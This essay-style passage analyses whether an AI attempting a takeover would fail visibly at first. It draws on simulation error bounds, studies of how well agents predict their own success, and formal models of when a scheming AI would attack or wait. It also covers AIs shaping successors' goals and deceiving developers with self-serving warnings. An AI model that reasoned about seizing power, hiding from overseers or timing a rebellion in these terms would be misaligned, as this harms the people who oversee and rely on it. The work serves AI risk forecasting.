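Robotics researchers have measured how much performance drops when something learned or planned in a simulation is tried in the real world, a loss they call the sim-to-real gap. For example, a robot arm that learned to pick up simulated cups might drop a real cup because the real one is more slippery. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, traces the gap to the approximations that every simulation makes, which can affect what the robot sees, how objects move, or how precisely its motors carry out a command.

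The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers train the robot in thousands of simulations, each with different friction, weights, lighting and delays. If the robot's control program copes with nearly all of them, it has a good chance of coping with the real world too, even if no simulation is exactly right. In one version, training starts from values measured on real equipment and widens each range as the robot improves. But as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, the robot can adapt only to the features that somebody chose to vary.

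Training in simulation alone can now be enough for some tasks. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes controllers trained entirely in simulation that picked up and placed real objects in four places they hadn't seen. Over 120 trials each, the best of them beat strong controllers trained on many real demonstrations. Simulation-trained controllers still often fail at harder tasks. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best one succeeded in 25% of real trials overall, putting a banana on a plate in four of ten attempts but hanging a mug on a rack in only one of ten.

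In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five controllers on 45 arrangements of household objects, first in a detailed simulation of a cheap robot arm and then on the arm itself. None of the controllers had trained on real data from his setup.

| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, using Galaxea 0.5 to grasp | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
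| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulation ranked the five controllers correctly but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 67 cases where a controller got different results in simulation and reality, it succeeded in the simulation and failed on the real arm. One reason was that the arm kept knocking the real plastic bin out of place because it was much lighter than the simulated one, a mismatch anyone could have found by weighing the bin.

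So an AI could probably use a simulation like this to pick the better of two plans, but not to judge whether that plan was good enough to try. Some simulations are too pessimistic instead. In *X2Real* (2026), a controller trained without any simulated data put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. An AI relying on that simulation would have rejected a plan that usually worked.

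Results from real factories are still rare. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins for Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that performance had dropped only slightly when it moved to the real line, after a few weeks of extra training. The companies haven't said how many attempts the robot made. The trial is good evidence that a robot can learn one factory job well with the factory's help, but it doesn't show that simulation alone would have been enough.

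### How errors grow with the length of a plan

Picking up a bracket takes a few seconds, while a plan to gain power might take months. The simulation lemma, a result in reinforcement learning theory, gives an upper bound on how wrong a simulation can be about a plan of a given length. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in work on how an agent should explore.

Suppose a plan has *H* steps and earns between 0 and 1 at each. Let *V* be what it would earn on average in the world and *V̂* what it earns in the simulation. The simulation may be wrong about the reward at each step by up to ε_R. It may also be wrong about what happens next by up to ε_T, which is the total of its errors in the probabilities of all the possible next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard result as

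|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε_R *H* + ε_T *H*(*H* − 1)/4

The second term grows with the square of the plan's length because a longer plan has more steps at which the simulation can wrongly predict what happens next, and each error can affect more later steps.

For example, suppose an AI secretly runs an online business that earns 1 unit a day until somebody exposes it. In its simulation this never happens, but the real chance is 1% at the end of each day. The simulation has the daily earnings right, so ε_R is 0. It puts the probability of carrying on 1 percentage point too high and the probability of exposure 1 point too low, so ε_T is 0.02. Over 10 days the lemma allows an error of up to 0.45 units (0.02 × 10 × 9/4). Over 100 days it allows up to 49.5 units, which is 110 times as much.

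The true error is somewhat smaller. Lobel and Parr show that the standard version counts some of the same mistakes more than once, because a plan that has already gone completely wrong can't go any more wrong. When ε_R is 0, their tighter limit is

*H* − (2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^*H*)

This gives about 37 units for 100 days. The error is that large for the secret business, which is a worst case because it never recovers once somebody exposes it. The AI would expect to earn 100 units but would earn about 63 on average. Over 1,000 days, it would expect 1,000 and earn about 100. If the plan required the business to still be running on the hundredth day, the simulation would predict certain success when the true chance was about 37% (0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37).

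In many plans, a mistake at one step can be corrected at the next. Researchers also limit the effect of simulation errors by simulating only a short way ahead, sometimes fewer than ten steps, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. After moving, a robot can check where its arm actually is and simulate the next few steps from there. A plotting AI could do the same, but it would have to start acting before it had rehearsed the rest of the plan. It also might not notice the most important change, which is that somebody has begun to suspect it.

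### Copying programs, objects and people

An AI can often copy software exactly. If a company uses a program that anyone can download, the AI can run the same version privately. With the same settings and inputs, it will normally get the same results. This makes computer intrusion the easiest part of a plot to rehearse.

The copy leaves out what surrounds the program, such as the company's data, its other users and the person who reads the security alerts. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) finds a similar sim-to-real gap for AI agents, which train on tidy practice tasks but later meet garbled text, brief service outages and irrelevant tools. It borrows the roboticists' remedy of adding such problems to the training. But too much practice in simulation may be why Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

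Engineers can't simulate physical objects exactly, but they can measure them and improve the simulation, as Hickok could have done with the bin. People are harder to simulate because nobody has equations for their behavior. The best current substitute is a language model told to answer as a particular kind of person would.

This works surprisingly well for averages. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar had GPT-4, a 2023 model, predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The team reports that the predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and remained good for studies that GPT-4 couldn't have read. But they overstated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Bickley. As with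 the robot arm, the predicted ranking of the effects was more reliable than their predicted size.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted the results of about 78% of 276 field experiments, which test what people do in ordinary life rather than what they say in surveys. *The AI interviewer*, which reports that figure, also describes a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. An AI's plots would probably often depend on interactions. A clerk might approve an odd request from a manager, or a large one from a stranger, but not one that is both large and odd on the day before an audit.

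Individuals are harder to predict than averages. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave them surveys and games played for money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each person. These are the results on questions from a long-running social survey:

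| Method | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, given only the person's age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row shows how consistent people are with themselves, so Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching that level. It did much worse on the games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. There it was no more accurate than assuming everyone would make the average choice, and the interviews didn't help. The simulated people were too rational. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing what they do when something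 is at stake.

A year of someone's email would give an AI more information than a two-hour interview, including a record of what the person did. But more text may not help much. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. If a person's emails don't show how they behave in an emergency, ten times as many may not either.

A simulation can also get an average roughly right without predicting how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 2,000 Americans with simulated "twins" in 12 experiments. Each twin was based on the person's answers to hundreds of questions. In one experiment, which tested how people react to the wording of a choice, the average effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins, but the twins gave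 almost no indication of which people would respond more strongly (a correlation of 0.003). In another, on whether people stick with something because they have already paid for it, the twins' average effect was large and in the wrong direction.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may do better. But a different set of twins, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), also matched their humans poorly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

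These results would be good enough for choosing the most persuasive of ten advertisements, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular official would obey a strange order. The participants also answered alone and had no reason to think anyone was plotting against them. In an institution, people ask each other what is going on, and one suspicious person can change what everyone else does. To simulate an institution, an AI would need to be right about each person and about who talks to whom, and small errors about individuals could add up as they do in the simulation lemma.

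### Facts that nobody thought to include

A simulation built from what the planner believes can't reveal a fact that the planner doesn't suspect, however much computing power it uses. The SEALs rehearsed in a compound with fences where the real one had solid walls, so more practice flights there wouldn't have taught them how solid walls affect a helicopter.

Simulation can still help with facts that the AI knows it doesn't know, because the AI can vary its assumptions about them and see which ones affect the outcome. If it simulated the earlier plan to move money out of a company's account, it would see that a phone call to confirm the transfer cuts the chance of success from 90% to 5%, while a different transfer fee changes almost nothing. It would then know to find out whether to expect a call, and could ignore the fee. This could greatly reduce the number of risky questions it has to ask.

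Changing one assumption at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Twenty assumptions that could each be true or false give about a million combinations (2²⁰). A computer could run them all for a simple piece of software, but probably not for a simulation in which dozens of imitated people talk to one another for a month. Even running every combination wouldn't test an assumption the AI didn't know it was making.

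Rehearsal would therefore remove mostly the failures the AI could have foreseen. Its first real attempt would be more likely to succeed, but if it failed, the cause would probably be something the AI had no response ready for. This leaves some reason to hope that early plans would fail visibly, though much less than if the AI had to learn everything by failing in public.

The AI could partly protect itself by simulating failures without specifying their cause. It might assume that it loses its bank account, see that the plan collapses, and open a second account at another bank. But the second account wouldn't help if both banks used the same company's fraud detection and froze the two accounts on the same afternoon.

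## Knowing its own ignorance, and the choice to act or wait

However much an AI had rehearsed, it would eventually have to estimate its chance of success and decide whether that was good enough. If it overestimated its chance, it might attack while it was still too weak, as titotal expects. Even with an accurate estimate, it might attack early because it didn't expect a better chance later.

### How to measure calibration

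A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Researchers test an AI in the same way by asking how likely it is to complete each task in a set and then letting it try.

Researchers commonly use three measures to score predictions. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Zero is perfect, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group similar predictions, find the gap between each group's average prediction and its success rate, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

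Suppose an AI attempts ten tasks and completes three of them:

| What it predicted | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 30% for every task | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the three it completed, 80% for the others | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1 |

An AI that completes 30% of its tasks and predicts a 30% chance of success for each one is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tasks it will complete. An AI that predicts 90% for the tasks it will complete and 80% for those it will fail ranks them perfectly but would take on far too many. A plotting AI would need good ranking to choose its best plan and good calibration to decide whether that plan was worth trying.

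### How well AI agents predict their own success

Before 2025, most researchers in this area tested whether models knew the answers to single questions. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether models can predict the result of a long series of actions, which a plotting AI would have to do.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) began with 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model tested overestimated how many it would solve, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models generally ranked them no better than older and smaller ones, and only the Claude models seemed to be improving.

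In another experiment, each model received offers of nine programming contracts in turn. A contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model had an even chance of being able to do each job, so accepting every contract would earn it nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half the time, which made it a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted and roughly broke even.

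All the models remained overconfident, including the ones that made money. Sonnet's predicted chance of success fell much less than the number of contracts it accepted, so it did better mainly by becoming more cautious. An AI might similarly hold back from a takeover without accurately judging its chances. But Sonnet became cautious after losing a few dollars, and an AI planning a takeover can't safely learn from failed attempts.

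Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. The models consistently accepted jobs above some level of confidence and turned down the rest. Most of their bad decisions came from estimates that were too high.

Experience during a task often didn't reduce overconfidence. When ten models worked on longer software repairs and made a new prediction after every step, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

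Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one agent attempt 100 harder programming tasks and another, running on the same model, estimate its chance of success. Estimates made before the work began tended to rank the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the result, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one case, an agent that had read only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main difficulty. An agent that had also seen the finished code, which didn't work, found it convincing and estimated 82%.

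Doubts that arose during the work weren't much use for predicting failure either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks where it succeeded as on tasks where it failed.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that on long web research tasks, models' confidence halfway through was a poor predictor of whether they would succeed, probably because they kept abandoning one line of search for another. Their confidence at the end was a much better predictor, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway confidence predicted success better on programming tasks, where earlier actions limit what an agent can do later.

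A takeover would probably be more like programming in this respect, since an AI can't unfreeze a bank account by trying another search. Li and colleagues recommend letting a research agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, but an AI attempting a takeover might not be able to start again.

A much more capable model showed the greatest overconfidence. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They later excluded 13, because somebody had already solved them or the statements were faulty. The model's predictions for the other 87 implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine.

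The model settled nine of 87 open conjectures, but its probability estimates earned a worse Brier score than giving 50% every time would have. The estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures, since it settled four of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and only five of the other 70. It was often confident because it mistook a plausible way to simplify a problem for a full proof.

These are the average predictions and results:

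| Model | Work | Time of prediction | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | Before starting | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Programming | After finishing | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | After finishing | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | After finishing | 61% | 27% |
| Five open-weight models | Web research | Halfway | 77% | 31% |

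Some of ChatGPT's overconfidence was probably the winner's curse again, because it chose its own problems and would have picked some that only looked easy. A plotting AI that chose the most promising of many plans would also tend to overestimate its chance of success. Suppose it considers twenty plans that each have a 10% chance of success, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-looking plan will seem to have about a 29% chance.

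### Whether overconfidence will last

Optimists hope overconfidence will persist as AI improves, but the evidence is mixed. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared a strong model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on computer tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. But on the harder set of tasks, all three models' predicted success rates fell less than their actual ones. If this pattern continues, even an AI that is well calibrated about programming might be badly overconfident about a takeover, which is harder than anything in these tests.

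*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that frontier models predicted their own behaviour about as well as smaller models did on four kinds of text-based test. The frontier models' predictions about themselves also fit the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seem to have learned more about how AI assistants behave in general, but not much about how they themselves differ.

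*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it, so capability may not be enough. Claude Mythos 5 may have done something like this when it grew less willing to admit that its targets were real as the evidence of this grew stronger. An AI that had spent months on a plot might similarly find reasons to believe in it.

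Some overconfidence is easy to correct, though. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the agents' overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this simply lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and the researchers got better calibration by adjusting the original estimates to fit the actual results. An AI with a record of its own predictions could make the same adjustment.

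Developers can also train a model to be better calibrated. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks and rewarded it when its stated confidence matched whether it eventually completed the task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. It learned to predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it still had trouble predicting which of several attempts at the same task would work.

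These corrections all rely on known results, which don't exist for takeovers. An AI might apply a general rule, such as subtracting a fixed amount from its confidence whenever a task was difficult, but the right amount would have been 13 points for GLM-5.2 on the easier computer tasks and 51 for ChatGPT on the conjectures. If a takeover plan seemed 60% likely to succeed, subtracting those amounts would give 47% and 9%.

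Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge limits the danger from several kinds of misaligned behaviour for now, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose an AI would have a chance *p*₀ of taking over if it acted now and *p*₁ if it acted next year. Let *h* be the chance that people replace it or catch it in the meantime, so that it never gets to try. If it cares only about its own takeover succeeding, waiting is better when

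(1 − *h*)*p*₁ > *p*₀

If *p*₀ is 10% and *p*₁ is 30%, the AI should wait unless *h* is more than two-thirds. If *h* is 40%, waiting gives it an 18% chance.

Overconfidence can reverse this choice. If the AI thought it had a 29% chance now, as in the example of the twenty plans, and still expected 30% next year, it would attack immediately. Its real chance would be 10%, whereas waiting would have given it 18%.

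Overrating both chances doesn't always make the AI attack early. If it doubled both, it would still wait. But if it added 25 percentage points to both, it would expect a 35% chance of success now and 33% if it waited (0.6 × 0.55), so it would attack now. An AI that was nearly certain any attack would succeed would have almost no reason to wait. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of the chance of success averaged 99% before the work began.

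An AI might also wait too long because it is overconfident about staying hidden. If it thought *h* was 10% when the true figure was 80%, it would expect waiting to give it a 27% chance of success, when the real chance was only 6%. People might then replace it with a newer model without knowing that it had been plotting, so they would get no warning from its misjudgement.

### The value of never rebelling

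The AI can also choose never to rebel. Let *u* be how much it values this, on a scale where a successful takeover is worth 1 and a failed attempt 0. It should attack now only if *p*₀ is greater than both (1 − *h*)*p*₁ and *u*. With *u* at 0.2, the AI in the example would never rebel, because its chance of success is only 10% now and 18% if it waits. If it wrongly thought it had a 29% chance now, it would attack. So offering a better life under human control would do less to stop an overconfident AI than a well-calibrated one.

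The value of *u* depends mostly on what the AI wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), imagines one that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might make a dozen before people caught and modified it, or 10⁷⁰ after a takeover. A takeover attempt with a one-in-a-billion chance of success would still yield 10⁶¹ paperclips on average. But an AI that only wanted there to be at least one paperclip could make one without a takeover, and taking over would add very little.

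Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula for the value of not rebelling when people might shut the AI down at any time. The AI gets a reward *r* at each step while it is running, and values a reward one step later at γ times as much. If people shut it down with probability *d* at each step, never rebelling is worth

*r*/(1 − γ(1 − *d*))

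An immediate takeover that costs the AI *C* is worth

γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*

With γ at 0.99 and *d* at 1%, never rebelling is worth about 50*r* and a takeover is worth 99*r* − *C*, so the AI prefers a takeover if *C* is below about 49*r*.

Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need at least about a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other penalty (50.25/99 ≈ 0.51). If the AI valued each step in control of the world ten times as much as a step under human control, a chance of about 5% would be enough. A risk of shutdown gives a far-sighted AI a motive to rebel, but it will make an attempt that is likely to fail only if it also values control of the world much more than operating under human control.

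Saklakov's AI either attacks immediately or never does, because its situation stays the same while it waits. An AI that was getting better at takeovers might do best to wait for a while and then attack. Suppose its chance of success starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a month, while each month it has a 5% chance of losing its opportunity. After nine months its chance of success is 19%. Waiting another month would raise this to 20%, but the risk of losing the opportunity cancels the gain (0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19). So it attacks, and fails about four times out of five, even though it knows its chances exactly.

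The argument that a capable AI would wait until it was likely to succeed therefore holds only if waiting is fairly safe. If the monthly risk were 1%, the same AI would wait until its chance of success was about 99%.

### Reasons to attack early

In the LessWrong post *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, RobertM gives several reasons why waiting might be dangerous for an AI. RobertM imagines a then-hypothetical GPT-5 that has just finished its main training. It has goals and understands its situation but can't reliably take over. Its developers are about to train it further, which may change its goals. Competitors are training their own models, and one may already be ahead without GPT-5 knowing, because its training data is out of date.

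If GPT-5 expects future AIs to do nothing it values, it loses little by attempting a takeover that will probably fail, and RobertM thinks the attempt would be its best choice. It might begin by telling its developers to stop training because their next model could kill them. The warning could be true, but it would leave out GPT-5's own reason for giving it.

A related argument concerns how fast an AI's goals change relative to its abilities. Training might alter its goals by accident, or the company might replace the model with a better one. But if its goals change gradually, the AI might accept each change and end up with goals it would once have fought to avoid.

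titotal's version is about rivalry. The longer an AI waits, the better its chance of defeating people, but the more AIs with different goals it will have to defeat afterwards. If all of them are equally likely to win that final contest, its overall chance is its chance against people divided by the number of AIs. Suppose it begins as the only AI, with a 1% chance against people that doubles every year, while the number of AIs grows by half each year. After six years it has a 64% chance against people but about eleven AIs to contend with, counting itself, so its overall chance is 5.6%. If the growth rates are the other way round, its overall chance never gets better than the 1% it started with, and it should attack at once.

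So the AIs that improve slowest have the most reason to attack early, and titotal expects a stream of doomed attacks if most AIs are like this. Some might also sabotage their rivals or report them to people. This argument assumes that AIs will fight to the death over fixed goals, which titotal considers unlikely. An AI that doesn't mind having its goals changed has no reason to rebel over an upgrade.

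An AI has the clearest reason to attack when people are already about to shut it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) calls it plausible that a very capable AI would not "go down without a fight" if its developers discovered it was misaligned. In the formula, *h* would be close to 1, so the AI would gain almost nothing by waiting. But its developers would already know it was misaligned, so they would learn less from a failed attack than from one nobody expected. The attack might still convince people outside the company.

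### Patience, successors and bargains

The best reply to the argument about replacement, which RobertM also gives, is the earlier point that an AI loses less by waiting if its successor will partly share its values. A failed attack could also prompt people to solve the alignment problem, and then no later AI would do what the first one wanted either.

To include this in the formula, let *b* be how much the AI values being replaced, on the same scale as before. Waiting is now better when

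(1 − *h*)*p*₁ + *hb* > *p*₀

Using the earlier figures for *p*₀ and *p*₁, the AI should wait even if it has an 80% chance of being replaced, as long as *b* is more than 0.05. This means its successor would have to achieve more than a twentieth of what the AI could achieve by taking over, so the two needn't be very similar. This applies only to replacement, because *b* would be close to zero if people caught the AI and learned how to prevent its kind of misalignment.

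Carlsmith considers why successive models might have similar goals. In his example, OpenAI keeps GPT-6 under control, but GPT-8 will be able to escape. GPT-6 has a reason to help GPT-8 if it will share GPT-6's goals. GPT-6 could try to ensure this by influencing GPT-7's training and relying on GPT-7 to do the same for GPT-8. GPT-6 would need to know how to pass on its goals and find opportunities to do so while people monitored it, and GPT-7 would then have to manage both too. Alternatively, similar training might give all three models similar goals without any plotting.

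Developers might be able to make successive models' goals less alike by changing each model's design and random starting point. This would make it harder for one model to rely on the next, but it would also give each model more reason to attack before its replacement arrived.

An impatient AI might not attempt a takeover. Carlsmith points out that an AI that cares only about the next six months gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Such an AI might pursue some smaller goal immediately and let its developers change it afterwards. People would learn something about what it wanted, but they wouldn't see a failed bid for power.

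A weak AI could also try to bargain by admitting that its goals differ from its developers' and offering to work honestly in return for something it wants, such as a promise to keep a copy of it. If it believed the promise, *u* would rise and rebellion would become less attractive. But it would have to reveal that it was misaligned before it knew how the developers would respond, and they might retrain it instead.

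Bargaining with rival AIs would be difficult too. In titotal's example, two AIs each get 50 if they both wait and 20 if they both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But attacking a rival that waits gains only one point, so a 2% risk of losing everything by attacking would outweigh that gain (1/51 ≈ 0.02). The bigger problem arises when an AI expects its rival to attack, because it can then get 20 by attacking but only 10 by waiting.

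A bargain with AIs that don't exist yet would be even harder. RobertM thinks a weak AI would have effectively no chance of arranging one.

### The most overconfident of many systems

A single badly mistaken AI could make the first attempt, even if most AIs judged their chances well. People disagree about how much AIs would vary. Some expect that the weakest systems that could conceivably take over would include a few that attack for no good reason. Others expect any system with even a 5% chance of taking over to be fairly rational. But an AI could be rational about most things and still judge its own future badly, since its developers may never have tested it on that.

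One blogger has argued that competition among AIs makes a premature takeover attempt more likely. In his scenario, the leading AIs differ in how well they judge their own abilities, and one will mistakenly think it can conquer the world before any of them can. It may then act right away for fear that another AI will act first. He compares this AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. Given his assumptions about competition and steady progress, he puts the chance of something like this at over 10%.

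He expects this AI to be good at things that give it plenty of feedback, such as manipulating public opinion, and to make mistakes about things like war, where it needs to understand cause and effect but has few chances to learn. It might then rely on indirect evidence, such as Yudkowsky's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build microscopic machinery, and lose a war because those claims led it to overestimate its chances.

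Hathidara's experiment supports part of this argument, because the model became better calibrated by learning how its attempts had turned out. An AI could get similar feedback on advertisements by making many predictions and checking them within days. It can also read about thousands of wars, but none began with an AI trying to seize control. It might realise that this made its estimate of its chances unreliable and wait, unless it was too worried about its rivals.

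The number of systems matters a great deal. If each of 50 AIs independently has a 2% chance of acting on a serious overestimate, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Even if overconfidence became rare, a premature attempt could still be likely. The first AI to act might also be unusual in other ways. For example, its company might be about to replace it, or its goals might be especially ambitious.

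However, 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their judgements aren't independent. If all 50 would make the same judgement, the chance of a premature attempt is only 2%, but any attack would involve all 50. Such an attack would be less likely to serve as an early warning and more likely to do serious damage.

Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict, before starting work, whether they would succeed at a task, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If 50 AIs made only five independent judgements between them, the chance of at least one premature attempt would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10).

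Copies of one model sometimes reach different judgements, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replays. If a model had a one-in-100,000 chance of wildly overrating a plan on any given day, about ten of a million copies would do so daily. They might not get far, because each would have only the access that came with its own job, and most copies it asked to join in would think the plan was a bad idea.

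## How often complex operations fail at the first attempt

An AI, or anyone trying to predict whether its early plans would fail, could look at how often difficult human plans have worked the first time, since there is no success rate for AI takeovers to look up. Good records exist for new rockets, coups, and attempts to kill national leaders.

### Rockets, coups and assassins

Seradata, which keeps a database of space launches, counts the early flights of new orbital rockets in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025). Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counts coup attempts, defined as open and illegal efforts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the state's leader. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) collects publicly reported attempts to assassinate national leaders.

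| Operation | Period | What counts as success | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a new rocket | 2010 to March 2025 | The flight goes as planned | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| Coup | 1950 to 2010 | The plotters hold power for at least seven days | 457 | 227 (50%) |
| Assassination | 1875 to 2004 | The leader dies | 298 | 59 (20%) |

Only the rocket figures are strictly about first attempts, because some plotters and assassins had tried before.

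If an AI did as well as these people and every failure was visible, the chance of a visible failure before its first success would be 45% at the rocket makers' rate, 50% at the coup plotters' and 80% at the assassins'. Capable people fail often enough to make the optimists' case plausible, but nobody could count on seeing a failure first.

Assassins may do worst partly because almost anyone with a gun can try. An officer who wants to lead a coup has to persuade other officers first, which may stop a hopeless plan before anyone attempts it. This fits titotal's view that attempting something takes much less ability than completing it.

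Rockets still often fail on their first launch, and the reason is less obvious. In 2006 The Space Review counted the first launch of each family of rockets since Sputnik and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. A critic replied in the same magazine that the earliest launches were a poor guide to modern ones, since hardly anyone then knew how to build a rocket. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* found that only three of the ten brand-new rockets launched since 2000 had failed on their first flight, which seemed to support the critic, but ten was too small a sample. The first-flight failure rate since 2010 is 45%, about the same as in the 2006 count.

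The likely reason is that many of the newer rockets came from companies that had never reached orbit. In Seradata's list, all five new models in China's long-established Long March series succeeded on their first flight, while the first orbital rockets of Astra, Firefly, Relativity and Isar all failed. These companies could read sixty years of rocket science and hire people who had built rockets elsewhere, but they still had to learn how their own rocket behaved. An AI carrying out its first plan would be in a similar position. Experienced builders can fail too, as Europe's Ariane 6 and Japan's H3 did.

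In Seradata's data, the failure rate falls to 27% on second flights and 6% on third flights. Some of this is due to learning, but the worst rockets also drop out because their makers go bankrupt or give up.

Engineers also tend to expect too few early failures. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* explains that the standard method of calculating a rocket's risk estimates the risk of a mature rocket, whose makers have already found and fixed most early faults. An AI that added up the known risks of its plan would make the same mistake, because it would leave out the problems a first attempt would reveal.

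Coup statistics depend on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are excluded and 41% if they are counted as failures. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

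### Falcon 1 and the gun-type bomb

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit. On the first flight, in March 2006, fuel leaked past a small aluminium nut and caught fire. Investigators concluded that the nut had corroded in the salty air of the Pacific island where the rocket stood. On the second flight, a year later, fuel sloshed in the upper stage until the rocket rolled out of control. The engineers had known about sloshing but judged the risk small enough to accept.

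The third failure, in August 2008, was harder to foresee. The first stage separated and then ran into the second because its new engine kept producing a little thrust briefly after shutdown. Ground tests hadn't revealed this thrust because it was too weak to notice at sea-level air pressure, but it was enough to cause a collision in the near-vacuum where the stages separated. SpaceX added a few seconds to the delay before separation, and the fourth flight reached orbit less than two months later.

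The first flight ended too early to reveal the sloshing, and the first two flights used an older engine, so they couldn't have revealed the new engine's lingering push. SpaceX could carry on because it still had some money and nobody was trying to stop it, but an AI whose plan failed in public three times would probably not get a fourth attempt.

The gun-type atomic bomb worked the first time. It fired one piece of enriched uranium into another so that together they could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, without ever having detonated one before. The test in New Mexico three weeks earlier was of a more complicated design that used plutonium. Enriched uranium was too scarce for a full test of the gun-type bomb.

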